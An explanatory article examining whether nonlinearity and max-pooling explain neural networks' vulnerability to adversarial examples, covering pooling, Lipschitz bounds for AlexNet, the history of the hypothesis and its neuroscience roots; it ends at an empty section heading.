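# Do nonlinearity and max-pooling explain why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples?

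## Linear and nonlinear parts of a network, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In images, the change is usually too slight for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They slightly altered photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had recognised correctly. The altered copies looked like the originals, but AlexNet labelled them as ostriches.

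Researchers still disagree about why this happens. An early explanation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, and one retelling specifically blamed max-pooling, an operation with a counterpart in models of the visual cortex. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews several later explanations and adds its own. Both of the older explanations concern linearity, so it helps to see first which parts of a network are linear and which are not.

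### From pixels to class scores

A small convolutional network, the classic design for images, can sort handwritten digits into ten classes. Its input is a 28 × 28 pixel greyscale picture, which is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

The first layer slides a filter over the picture. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 × 3, whose values come from training. At each position the layer multiplies nine pixel values by the nine weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. Suppose the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The sum is then large and positive where the picture brightens from left to right, and large and negative where it darkens. The filter fits at 26 × 26 positions, so it produces a 26 × 26 grid of sums, called a feature map. With eight filters, the layer produces eight maps.

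All of this is linear. A function f is linear if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for any two inputs, and if multiplying the input by any number multiplies the output by the same number. Strictly speaking, the bias makes the layer "affine", meaning linear plus a constant, but papers on adversarial examples mostly call both linear.

An activation function then acts on each number separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is not additive, since ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3 but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. However, its graph is a straight line on either side of zero, so it is called piecewise linear.

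A pooling layer then shrinks each map by cutting it into 2 × 2 windows and keeping one number from each, which leaves 13 × 13 values per map and 1,352 in all. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of these values, one class score for each digit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax is nonlinear but never changes the order of the scores, so the class with the largest score also gets the largest probability.

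### Max-pooling and average pooling

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and average pooling takes the mean. The *Pooling* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the example of a window holding 0, 1, 3 and 4, for which max-pooling returns 4 and average pooling returns 2.

A second window has the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, so its maximum is 4 and its mean is 1. Adding the two windows entry by entry gives 4, 1, 3 and 4.

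| | First window | Second window | Results added | Pooling the summed window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Average pooling | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Average pooling gives the same answer whether one pools first or adds first, for every pair of windows, because a mean is a weighted sum with equal weights. Max-pooling gives 8 if one pools first and 4 if one adds first, and one such mismatch is enough to show that it is nonlinear.

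Max-pooling is only mildly nonlinear, however. As long as the same entry stays the largest, max-pooling copies that entry, and changes to the other three have no effect. The slope changes only where a different entry becomes the largest, so max-pooling is piecewise linear, like the ReLU. Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, give the identity max(a, b) = (ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b)/2. A few ReLUs and some additions can therefore compute max-pooling over two values, and repeating this in pairs covers larger windows. They also note that designers have moved away from max-pooling. AlexNet had several max-pooling layers, while many of the later and much deeper residual networks (ResNets) have only one.

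### Why depth needs nonlinearity

If every layer were linear, stacking them would gain nothing. Let one layer compute W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is its matrix of weights and b₁ its biases, and let the next apply W₂ and b₂ to the result. Multiplying out gives

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁. The same step removes a third layer, or a hundredth. As Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 5*, puts it, deep linear networks are no more expressive than linear regression.

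A two-layer network with one input, x, shows what a ReLU changes. Suppose the first layer computes 2x + 1 and the second multiplies the result by 3 and subtracts 4. Together they compute 6x − 1, a straight line. Adding a ReLU between them changes the function to 3·max(0, 2x + 1) − 4, which is flat at −4 up to x = −0.5 and rises with slope 6 after that. A single linear layer cannot produce this bend. With enough bends, a network can approximate practically any function.

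Image recognition needs some of this freedom. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives the example of brightening one particular pixel. In a linear model, this must make "dog" more likely in every picture or less likely in every picture, although what a pixel means depends on the pixels around it.

### How researchers measure the change

*RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), defines a successful attack on an image x with correct label y as a permitted change δ such that the class with the highest score at x + δ is no longer y. The permitted changes are normally all those up to some size ε, the perturbation budget, which researchers pick small enough that the true label should stay the same.

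Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. The max norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest absolute change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attacker shifts four pixels by 0.03 each. The max norm of that change is 0.03 and its ℓ2 norm is √(4 × 0.0009) = 0.06. Shifting only one pixel, by 0.06, gives the same ℓ2 norm but twice the max norm. Under a max-norm limit, an attacker can change every value slightly, while an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values.

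For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, RobustBench sets the budget at 8/255 in the max norm (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. These budgets are far from equivalent, since moving all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the max-norm budget is 4/255. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a max-norm budget of 0.25, which is large but defensible because each pixel records little more than whether there is ink. A claim that a model "resists attacks" means little without the norm, budget and dataset. Older figures also need care. For example, the "distortion" that Szegedy and colleagues report is a root mean square per pixel, and on MNIST multiplying it by 28 gives the ℓ2 norm.

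Whether a change to an image is chosen deliberately matters more than how large it is. One of the small MNIST networks in their experiments misclassified every image after adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058. Random noise at 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors on the same images.

### Attacks and defences

An attacker usually uses the input gradient to find such a change. The loss function used in training measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the input gradient lists, for every pixel, how fast that loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. A one-step attack computes this gradient once and uses it to change the input in a single step. The best known is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

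An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range without outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find a perturbation with a much higher loss.

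They also gave adversarial training its usual formulation. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images, one minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over the weights θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice an attack such as PGD supplies an approximate worst case at every training step, made against the network as it then stands.

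Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would count the inputs for which no permitted change causes an error, but computing that exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size. An attack can show that a harmful change exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none. Croce and colleagues therefore treat measured robust accuracy as an upper bound, which a weak attack can leave far too high. Their benchmark tightens the bound with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from that benchmark. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. More than a decade of work has greatly reduced the vulnerability but has not removed it.

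Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning one made for one model often fools another that the attacker never examined. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest direct attack they tried and 64% against transferred examples.

Gradient masking makes a network appear robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a simple case: if the softmax output saturates, the computed loss and its gradient can both be zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction for changing the input. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attack that needs no gradients, or one that transfers examples from another model, may find them. Any experiment that swaps one activation function or pooling operation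 for another can therefore be misleading, since the swap can make the gradients useless without making the network less vulnerable.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

People who call a network nonlinear may have any of three properties in mind.

In one sense, a network is nonlinear if it contains nonlinear units. A single ReLU or max-pooling layer is enough, so practically every deep network is nonlinear in this sense, whether or not it is robust. Training does not change this because it is a property of the network's design.

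Another is that the network is far from linear over the whole input space. Matoba and colleagues note that, for networks built from piecewise linear parts, a common measure of nonlinearity is the number of regions in which the function is exactly linear. The one-input network above, 3·max(0, 2x + 1) − 4, has two such regions, while a large image classifier has a vast number.

An attack depends most directly on whether the network is far from linear within the attacker's budget, that is, in the small neighbourhood of a real image that the attacker can reach. The one-input network contains a nonlinear unit and bends at −0.5, but it is exactly linear within a budget of 0.1 around x = 1. The bend is within reach at x = −0.45 with the same budget, or at x = 1 with a budget of 2. Smooth activation functions behave similarly. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1,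 has the value 0.5 and the slope 0.25 at zero. Its tangent line there gives 0.525 for an input of 0.1, which is correct to three decimals, but 1.5 for an input of 4, where the true value is 0.98.

Two networks with the same units can differ in the local curvature of their decision boundaries, the surfaces where two class scores are equal. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature near CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter in networks with the same architecture, and the training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did.

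Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings. Szegedy and colleagues called a network's output "a highly nonlinear function of its input", which is a fair description of the function as a whole. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that ReLUs are among the units "intentionally designed to behave in very linear ways", and their argument concerns the network's response to a small change in its input. Both statements can be true of the same network, and neither settles what makes it vulnerable. The cause could be nonlinear units such as max-pooling, the whole function being so far from linear, the function being too close to linear (or not close enough) over the range of changes an attacker can make, or something that has little to do with linearity.

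## What the first explanation said, and how max-pooling entered it

No early paper sets out the nonlinearity explanation in full. Goodfellow and colleagues described it briefly in order to reject it, and later surveys attributed it to the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples. That paper only partly supports the attribution, and it does not support later claims about max-pooling in particular.

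### The wording of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that deep networks learn mappings from input to output that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". Taken literally, this is false, because convolution, the ReLU, pooling and softmax are all continuous, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous. The class scores therefore change without jumps, and only the predicted label jumps at the boundary between two classes, as it does in every classifier. Their experiments showed that this boundary lies very close to ordinary images.

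"Intriguing properties of neural networks" uses the phrase "highly nonlinear" at the start of its discussion of adversarial examples. It then cites an older argument for depth, that a deep stack of nonlinear layers lets a network give sensible answers for inputs far from its training examples, such as a familiar object seen from a new viewpoint. That argument assumes the network also behaves well close to its training examples, and the paper's main result is that it does not. The passage uses nonlinearity to explain a strength of deep networks and does not blame it for their vulnerability to adversarial examples.

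Szegedy and colleagues come closer to blaming nonlinearity in their paper's abstract. They write that deep networks are highly expressive and that "their expressiveness is the reason they succeed", but that it also causes networks to learn uninterpretable solutions that could have counter-intuitive properties. Vulnerability to adversarial examples is one of the two such properties they report. Much of a network's expressiveness comes from its nonlinear layers, so a reader could infer that nonlinearity explains the vulnerability, but Szegedy and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. Expressiveness also depends on the number of layers and units, and they ran no experiment to separate these influences.

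They do mention the ReLU and max-pooling when they analyze how much each layer can amplify a small change. They treat both as contractive, meaning that neither can increase the distance between two inputs.

### Rare but dense, like the rational numbers

They did try to explain why a network that classifies new photographs well would fail on near-copies of them. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling the inputs around an image. Their "possible explanation" was that these examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they form a dense set, "much like the rational numbers", so one lies near virtually every test image. They added that they did not deeply understand how often such examples appear.

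A set of numbers is dense if every interval, however short, contains a member of it. The rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are dense, yet a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use this fact to construct a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It classifies randomly drawn test numbers correctly with probability 1, although misclassified numbers lie arbitrarily close to each of them.

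The classifier shows that the two halves of the puzzle are compatible. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* reports that participants in a November 2014 discussion had also observed that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set without any effect on its average error. The note-taker agreed, but doubted that anyone could prove that real networks have such a set. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had named a mechanism. They asked why a deep network would learn a rule as strange as the one in their example, and what would create the pockets.

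Because a network's scores are continuous, its adversarial examples cannot literally be dense like the rational numbers. Let s(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that the network is right where s is positive and wrong where it is negative. If s is 2 at some image, it stays above zero within some distance of that image, so no adversarial example lies that close, as some would if the set were dense. Similarly, any input where s is negative is surrounded by a region where s is also negative, so the adversarial inputs fill a positive volume, whereas the rational numbers have a total length of zero. The comparison can only loosely describe regions that random sampling nearly always misses but that come within a small distance of nearly every image.

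Even this weaker description does not require a strongly curved function. Suppose the boundary near a 784-pixel digit is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1. A change of length 1 aimed straight at the boundary reaches it. A random change of length 5 is spread over 784 directions, so its component toward the boundary is typically only about 5/√784 ≈ 0.18, and it reaches the boundary about once in a hundred million tries. Someone sampling at random around the digit would therefore find errors extremely rare, even though the boundary has no pockets.

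Some later papers misstate the comparison with the rational numbers. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares the input domain, rather than the adversarial pockets, to the rational numbers, and says the rational numbers are "not dense", although they are. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, calls the pockets "low-probability, high-density". The original idea was coherent because it used "dense" in the mathematical sense. In statistics, a high-density region is one where data are common, so the survey's phrase comes close to contradicting itself.

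### How the account acquired an author

Goodfellow and colleagues refer to the nonlinearity explanation three times. In the abstract they write that early attempts at explanation "focused on nonlinearity and overfitting". In the introduction they mention "speculative explanations" based on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little model averaging and too little regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). Later they say that previous explanations relied on the "supposed highly non-linear nature" of networks. They don't cite anyone or mention pooling in any of the three passages.

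Two of the three authors, Goodfellow and Szegedy, had also worked on the 2013 paper, so they were well placed to know what people in the field were guessing, including guesses that may never have appeared in print. The authors also complain that people often took adversarial examples for a flaw specific to deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem. Their complaint suggests a widespread assumption more than a worked-out theory.

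In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, under the heading "High Non-Linearity Hypothesis", Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) say that Szegedy and colleagues argued that high nonlinearity contributes to the formation of the pockets. This combines two separate remarks in the original paper, one about the network's output being highly nonlinear and one about where adversarial examples lie. The same survey mentions later researchers, including Gu and Rigazio, who accepted the pockets but blamed them mainly on poor training objectives and procedures and on limited data, rather than on nonlinear units.

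Zhang and Li (2019), in *Adversarial Examples*, attribute the suspicion about "extreme nonlinearity" to "other researchers" and cite a 2018 paper by Philipp and Carbonell. That paper cannot be the origin of the view, because Goodfellow and colleagues were already disputing it in 2014. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) repeats the contrast with "initial speculations" without crediting anyone, and Goodfellow and colleagues' text does not support a more specific attribution.

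Popular writing soon treated the account as an error. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on the data-science site KDnuggets, lists it as a myth and says that deep models seem to behave too linearly. By contrast, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists "too nonlinear" and "too linear" side by side among past explanations, and criticizes the whole list because no explanation on it is simple, intuitive and experimentally testable.

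Goodfellow and colleagues mention overfitting alongside nonlinearity, but it is a separate idea. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training set that do not hold elsewhere. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, if overfitting were the explanation, separately trained models should fail on very different inputs, and low-capacity models such as linear ones should not be vulnerable. The lecture slides of Goodfellow (2016) contrast overfitting with "excessive linearity", and nonlinearity no longer has its own slide. But evidence against overfitting is not necessarily evidence against nonlinearity. Two networks trained on different photographs could learn much the same sharply bent function and share adversarial examples because of its shape.

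### Buckner's account of max-pooling

The version that singles out max-pooling comes from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. In the preprint *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) wrote that the "first idea explored" was that the nonlinearity that gives the networks much of their power also makes them vulnerable. This is close to what the 2013 abstract says about expressiveness, but Buckner cites Goodfellow and colleagues, whose paper mentions the idea only to argue against it.

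Buckner explains that modern networks mix units that compute linear combinations of their inputs with units that compute nonlinear functions. His example of a nonlinear function is max-pooling, which he says was intended to simulate complex cells in the visual cortex. He refers readers to his 2019 survey of deep learning for the technical background. He doesn't name any researcher who proposed max-pooling as the cause or defend the proposal himself. In the next sentence, he reports that the real problem turned out to be that the models are still too linear.

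Max-pooling stands out in this account partly because of how Buckner classifies the parts of a network. He contrasts pooling with "more linear operations" and describes small differences building up through many layers of ReLU processing, which groups the ReLU with the linear operations. Mathematically, the ReLU and max-pooling belong together, since both are piecewise linear. The paper he cites by Goodfellow and colleagues lists maxout, which takes a maximum as max-pooling does, among units designed to behave in very linear ways. Maxout selects the largest of several weighted sums of the same inputs, whereas max-pooling selects the largest of one filter's outputs at neighbouring positions.

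His description of the linear account also differs from theirs. He writes that models are too linear at points "far away in data space" from their training examples. That fits the nonsense images he discusses in the same section, which look meaningless to people but which networks label with high confidence. It fits standard adversarial examples less well, because they differ only slightly from real photographs.

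Buckner dropped the passage before publishing the article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2020 as *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. The early ideas he names there are that networks overfit noise and that they are too sensitive to fine detail; he doesn't include nonlinearity or max-pooling. He gives no reason for the change, which he may have made just as easily for length as for accuracy. He still expects a network's design to matter. Some image generators produce checkerboard patterns because of the step size in one of their layers, and by analogy he thinks it likely that particular architectures or training settings produce particular features that adversarial attacks exploit.

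### What the hypothesis would predict

No one stated the nonlinearity account in full, but a reasonable version would run as follows. Training constrains a network mainly at its training images. Between them, a function made of very many linear pieces may bend so often that even a tiny step from an image leads onto pieces with quite different slopes. On some of those pieces, the network's output could change quickly toward another class. Random noise would seldom reach them, but an attacker who follows the gradient would.

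Max-pooling could contribute to adversarial vulnerability only by switching which input it copies, because a contractive layer cannot amplify the perturbation itself. Suppose the two largest entries in a window are 4.00 and 3.99, and an attacker raises the smaller one by 0.02. The output rises by only 0.01, to 4.01, but the layer now copies a different entry. Further changes to that entry pass to the output, while changes to the other have no effect as long as it stays smaller. A large image classifier has thousands of windows, and if a small perturbation caused this switch in many of them, the network's gradient would soon differ from its value at the original image.

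Stated this way, the hypothesis has consequences that researchers can check:

- Models without nonlinear layers should resist small changes much better than deep networks do.
- A one-step attack such as FGSM should usually fail, because it relies on the gradient at the starting image alone.
- Near vulnerable images, measurements of trained networks should find sharp changes of slope within the perturbation budget.
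- If max-pooling in particular is to blame, replacing it with average pooling should raise robust accuracy, and the gain should survive attacks that get around gradient masking. ResNets, which make less use of max-pooling, should be clearly safer than AlexNet.

There was evidence against the nonlinearity part of the hypothesis from the beginning. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that Szegedy and colleagues had already found shallow softmax regression, a model with no hidden layers, to be vulnerable too. Zhang and Li go further and conclude that vulnerable linear models refute the nonlinearity account. But these models show only that nonlinearity isn't necessary for adversarial examples. It may still make deep networks more vulnerable than they would otherwise be, or deep networks may be vulnerable for other reasons.

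This weaker version still has supporters. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues against the linear account because iterative attacks work better than single-step ones, which it takes as a sign that local nonlinearity is a critical factor. This is evidence against exact linearity. If the loss were exactly linear across the whole perturbation budget, a single step would find the most damaging change and further steps would gain nothing. But the comparison shows only that nonlinearity helps an attacker do more damage, and a network can be vulnerable to the first step as well.

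### Simple cells and complex cells

Buckner's account also traces max-pooling back to cells in the primary visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described these cells in 1962, after recording from single neurons in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots and bars of light onto a screen.

Each cell responds to a limited patch of the visual field, its receptive field. In what Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells, this patch consists of elongated, side-by-side strips. Light on an excitatory strip makes the cell fire more, and light on an inhibitory strip makes it fire less. The cell therefore responds best to a bar or edge at one orientation and in one place, and Hubel and Wiesel could largely predict its response to a shape by adding up the effects of the parts. A convolutional filter with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right column responds in much the same way to a vertical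 edge at one position in a picture.

Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they respond to a suitable bar across a range of positions, and Hubel and Wiesel could not divide their receptive fields into separate excitatory and inhibitory strips. They proposed that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly shifted receptive fields. Wherever the bar falls within the complex cell's receptive field, it excites some of these simple cells, which then excite the complex cell. The proposal describes how the cells are connected, but not whether a complex cell adds up its inputs, responds to the largest one or does something else with them.

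### Fukushima's neocognitron did not take a maximum

Kunihiko Fukushima turned this scheme into a working pattern recogniser, the neocognitron, which he published in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. It alternates layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, with layers of C-cells, named after complex cells. An S-cell weighs its excitatory inputs against an inhibitory one and replaces a negative result with zero, as a ReLU does. A C-cell receives the outputs of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, so it still responds when the feature shifts slightly.

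Buckner cites the 1979 paper when he writes that max-pooling was meant to simulate complex cells. Fukushima's C-cells pool their inputs, but without taking a maximum. Each C-cell computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights, reduces it by an inhibitory signal, and passes the result through a function that levels off, x/(α + x) for positive x. Its output is a graded signal of whether the feature is present anywhere nearby. With α = 1, and ignoring the weights and inhibition, one active input of strength 1 gives an output of 0.5, two give 0.67 and four give 0.8, whereas a maximum would be 1 in all three cases.

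Later convolutional networks did not all switch to the maximum either. In LeNet-5, Yann LeCun and colleagues' 1998 digit recogniser, the pooling layers add up the four values in each window, multiply the sum by a trained coefficient and add a bias. Juyang Weng and colleagues had already used maxima in their Cresceptron network in 1992. In 2010 Dominik Scherer, Andreas Müller and Sven Behnke compared the two approaches for object recognition and found that max-pooling gave clearly better accuracy, which is an engineering reason to prefer it regardless of how complex cells work.

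### The maximum as a theory of the cortex

In 1999 the neuroscientists Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published a model of object recognition in the cortex in which some units respond as strongly as their most active input. They called this the MAX operation, and the model became known as HMAX. As in the neocognitron, its layers alternate between units that combine features into more complicated ones and units that pool over positions and sizes.

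Riesenhuber and Poggio argued that summing cells' responses confuses situations a recogniser has to distinguish. Suppose four simple cells respond to a vertical edge at four positions. If one matches well, their responses might be 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If there is only a vague texture everywhere, all four might respond at 0.3. Both sets add up to 1.2, but their maxima are 0.9 and 0.3. Taking the maximum also makes the unit less sensitive to clutter, since weaker responses to other objects nearby don't alter the result. On this view, the MAX operation makes recognition more stable. But the disturbances they considered were shifts, changes of size and background objects, none of which is chosen to deceive the network.

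The main rival is the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen proposed in 1985 to explain how people perceive motion. It later became a standard description of complex cells. The model uses two linear filters with the same orientation and stripe width, shifted a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds the squares of their outputs. Suppose a thin bar at position θ, measured as an angle within the cycle, produces outputs of cos θ and sin θ. Their squares add up to 1 wherever the bar is, so the response does not depend on position, even though the model never takes a maximum.

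Two bars shown together separate the models. The filters are linear, so their outputs add before squaring, and the energy of the pair is

(cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)² + (sin θ₁ + sin θ₂)² = 2 + 2 cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

Each bar alone gives a response of 1. Together they give 3 when they are a sixth of a cycle apart, 2 at a quarter of a cycle and 0 at half a cycle. A MAX unit whose inputs each respond to only one of the bars gives 1 at all three spacings.

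Ilan Lampl and David Ferster, with Poggio and Riesenhuber, ran this kind of test in 2004. They recorded from inside complex cells in the cat's primary visual cortex while showing two bars separately and then together. In many of the cells, the response to the pair was close to the larger of the two single responses, as the MAX operation predicts. In a 2007 follow-up, Ian Finn and Ferster found a wide range of behaviour, from cells whose response depended on the distance between the bars, as in the energy model, to cells that looked purely MAX-like. Even a MAX-like response doesn't prove that the cell computes a maximum, because a sum that levels off, like Fukushima's, is also only slightly larger for two strong inputs than for one.

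### How close the analogy is

Max-pooling resembles a complex cell most closely in its wiring. Both combine detectors of one feature at neighbouring positions, and both lose some information about exactly where the feature was. Taking the maximum matches the responses of some recorded complex cells but not others. Buckner also overstates what complex cells do when he links them to recognition across changes of rotation and pose as well as location. A complex cell in the primary visual cortex tolerates a shift in position but remains selective for orientation, so it stops responding to a bar that is turned far enough. In HMAX and similar models, broader tolerance comes from many stages working together.

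Buckner points out that the linear operations were modelled on the brain too, because they follow the behaviour of simple cells. He adds that it is unclear how a network could recognise objects or model the visual cortex without combining linear and nonlinear processing. His first point also applies to the ReLU, because Fukushima's S-cells used rectification. Convolution, rectification and pooling all have counterparts in the same few millimetres of cortex, so pooling's biological origin is not a reason to single it out as the cause of adversarial examples.

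Even if complex cells take something like a maximum, the fact that people still see the photograph correctly doesn't rule out max-pooling as a sufficient cause of the problem, because brains differ from image classifiers in many other ways. Buckner also mentions an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered images misled people who had only a limited time to look. Researchers have since put a model of the primary visual cortex, with simple and complex cells, at the front of an ordinary network, which allows a more direct test than arguing from max-pooling's biological origins.

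## How much each layer can amplify a small change

An invisible change to an image can alter a network's answer only if the layers turn a small difference in pixels into a large enough difference in class scores. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can amplify a difference between inputs. Szegedy and colleagues bounded this constant for the layers of AlexNet, which is the most direct mathematical test of whether max-pooling could cause this vulnerability.

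### The product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

holds for every input x and every change r. The bars stand for the length of a vector, here the ℓ2 length unless another norm is named. The function 3x has the constant 3, for example, and a function is contractive if its constant is at most 1.

For a stack of layers, one applies the definition repeatedly. Suppose the first layer has the constant L₁ and the second L₂. A change r to the input moves the first layer's output by at most L₁‖r‖. The second layer receives that change and stretches it by at most L₂, so its own output moves by at most L₂L₁‖r‖. Continuing through K layers gives

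L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

The ReLU contributes a factor of 1 to this product. Its slope is 0 or 1, so it can bring two numbers closer together but never move them further apart. For example, it maps 3 and −2, which are 5 apart, to 3 and 0, which are 3 apart.

A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds biases turns a change r in the input into a change Wr in the output, because the biases cancel when one output is subtracted from the other. W can stretch a vector by at most a factor equal to W's largest singular value. For example, the matrix whose two rows are both (1, 1) turns (1, 1) into (2, 2), which is twice as long, and turns (1, −1) into zero. Its largest singular value is 2, but only changes along the first direction grow that much. A convolution also corresponds to a matrix, though a very large one. Szegedy and colleagues found its largest singular value from the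 Fourier transforms of the filters.

The paper's argument about max-pooling is one line long. Near any input, the layer copies some of its input values and discards the others, which does not seem able to amplify a change. On this reasoning, max-pooling also contributes a factor of at most 1, so only the weight matrices can amplify a change.

### The bounds for AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. Szegedy and colleagues obtained these upper bounds:

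| Layer | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

The product is about 793,000. It leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, for which the paper has a formula but no number.

All eight factors come from linear operations. If the bounds indicate where amplification happens, it happens in the weights, which depend on training. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, computed the same kind of product for another trained AlexNet and got 36.2 million. They attributed the difference to the weights.

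### Overlapping windows

The one-line argument about max-pooling fails when the pooling windows overlap. A value can then be the largest in several windows, and the layer copies it to several outputs. AlexNet's windows overlap because they are 3 × 3 but move only two positions at a time.

Max-pooling can amplify a small change when its windows overlap. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) gives the example of a row of seven numbers: 1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1. Windows of three, moving two places at a time, have maxima of 4, 4 and 3. If the 4 in the input rises by 0.1, the first two outputs both rise by 0.1, because both windows contain it. The change in the output has length √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14, which is √2 times the change in the input.

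A short proof covers both cases. Let a be the values in one window before the change and b the values after it, and suppose that a has the larger maximum, at entry i. Since the maximum of b is at least bᵢ,

max a − max b ≤ aᵢ − bᵢ.

The same argument works with a and b exchanged. The pooled value therefore never changes by more than the entry that changes most, and so never by more than the length of the change within that window. This holds even if a different entry becomes the largest.

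If the windows don't overlap, each entry's squared change appears at most once in the sum of the squares of these lengths over all windows. The sum therefore cannot exceed ‖r‖², and the layer is contractive. If an entry can belong to as many as m windows, its squared change may appear m times, so the constant is at most √m. Raising a single value that is already the largest in all m of its windows reaches this bound.

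With 3 × 3 windows and steps of two, a value can belong to four windows, two in each direction, so m = 4 and the constant is 2. AlexNet has three such layers, which together can amplify a change by a factor of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The corrected product bound is about 6.3 million.

The appendix to *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) gives the general formula, but the error has persisted. Scaman and Virmaux give max-pooling a constant of 1 without mentioning overlap, as does *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018). *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) allows for overlap in average pooling but not in max-pooling.

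The correction matters for anyone who needs a guaranteed bound, but it adds little support to the claim that max-pooling makes networks vulnerable. A factor of 8 is three doublings, compared with nearly twenty for 793,000. Both numbers are upper limits, so they do not measure how much each kind of layer contributes. Still, AlexNet's pooling layers cannot account for any amplification beyond a factor of 8. Pooling cannot amplify a change in a network whose windows do not overlap, and the small MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled had no pooling layers. This rules out max-pooling as the main amplifier.

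### Max-pooling compared with average pooling

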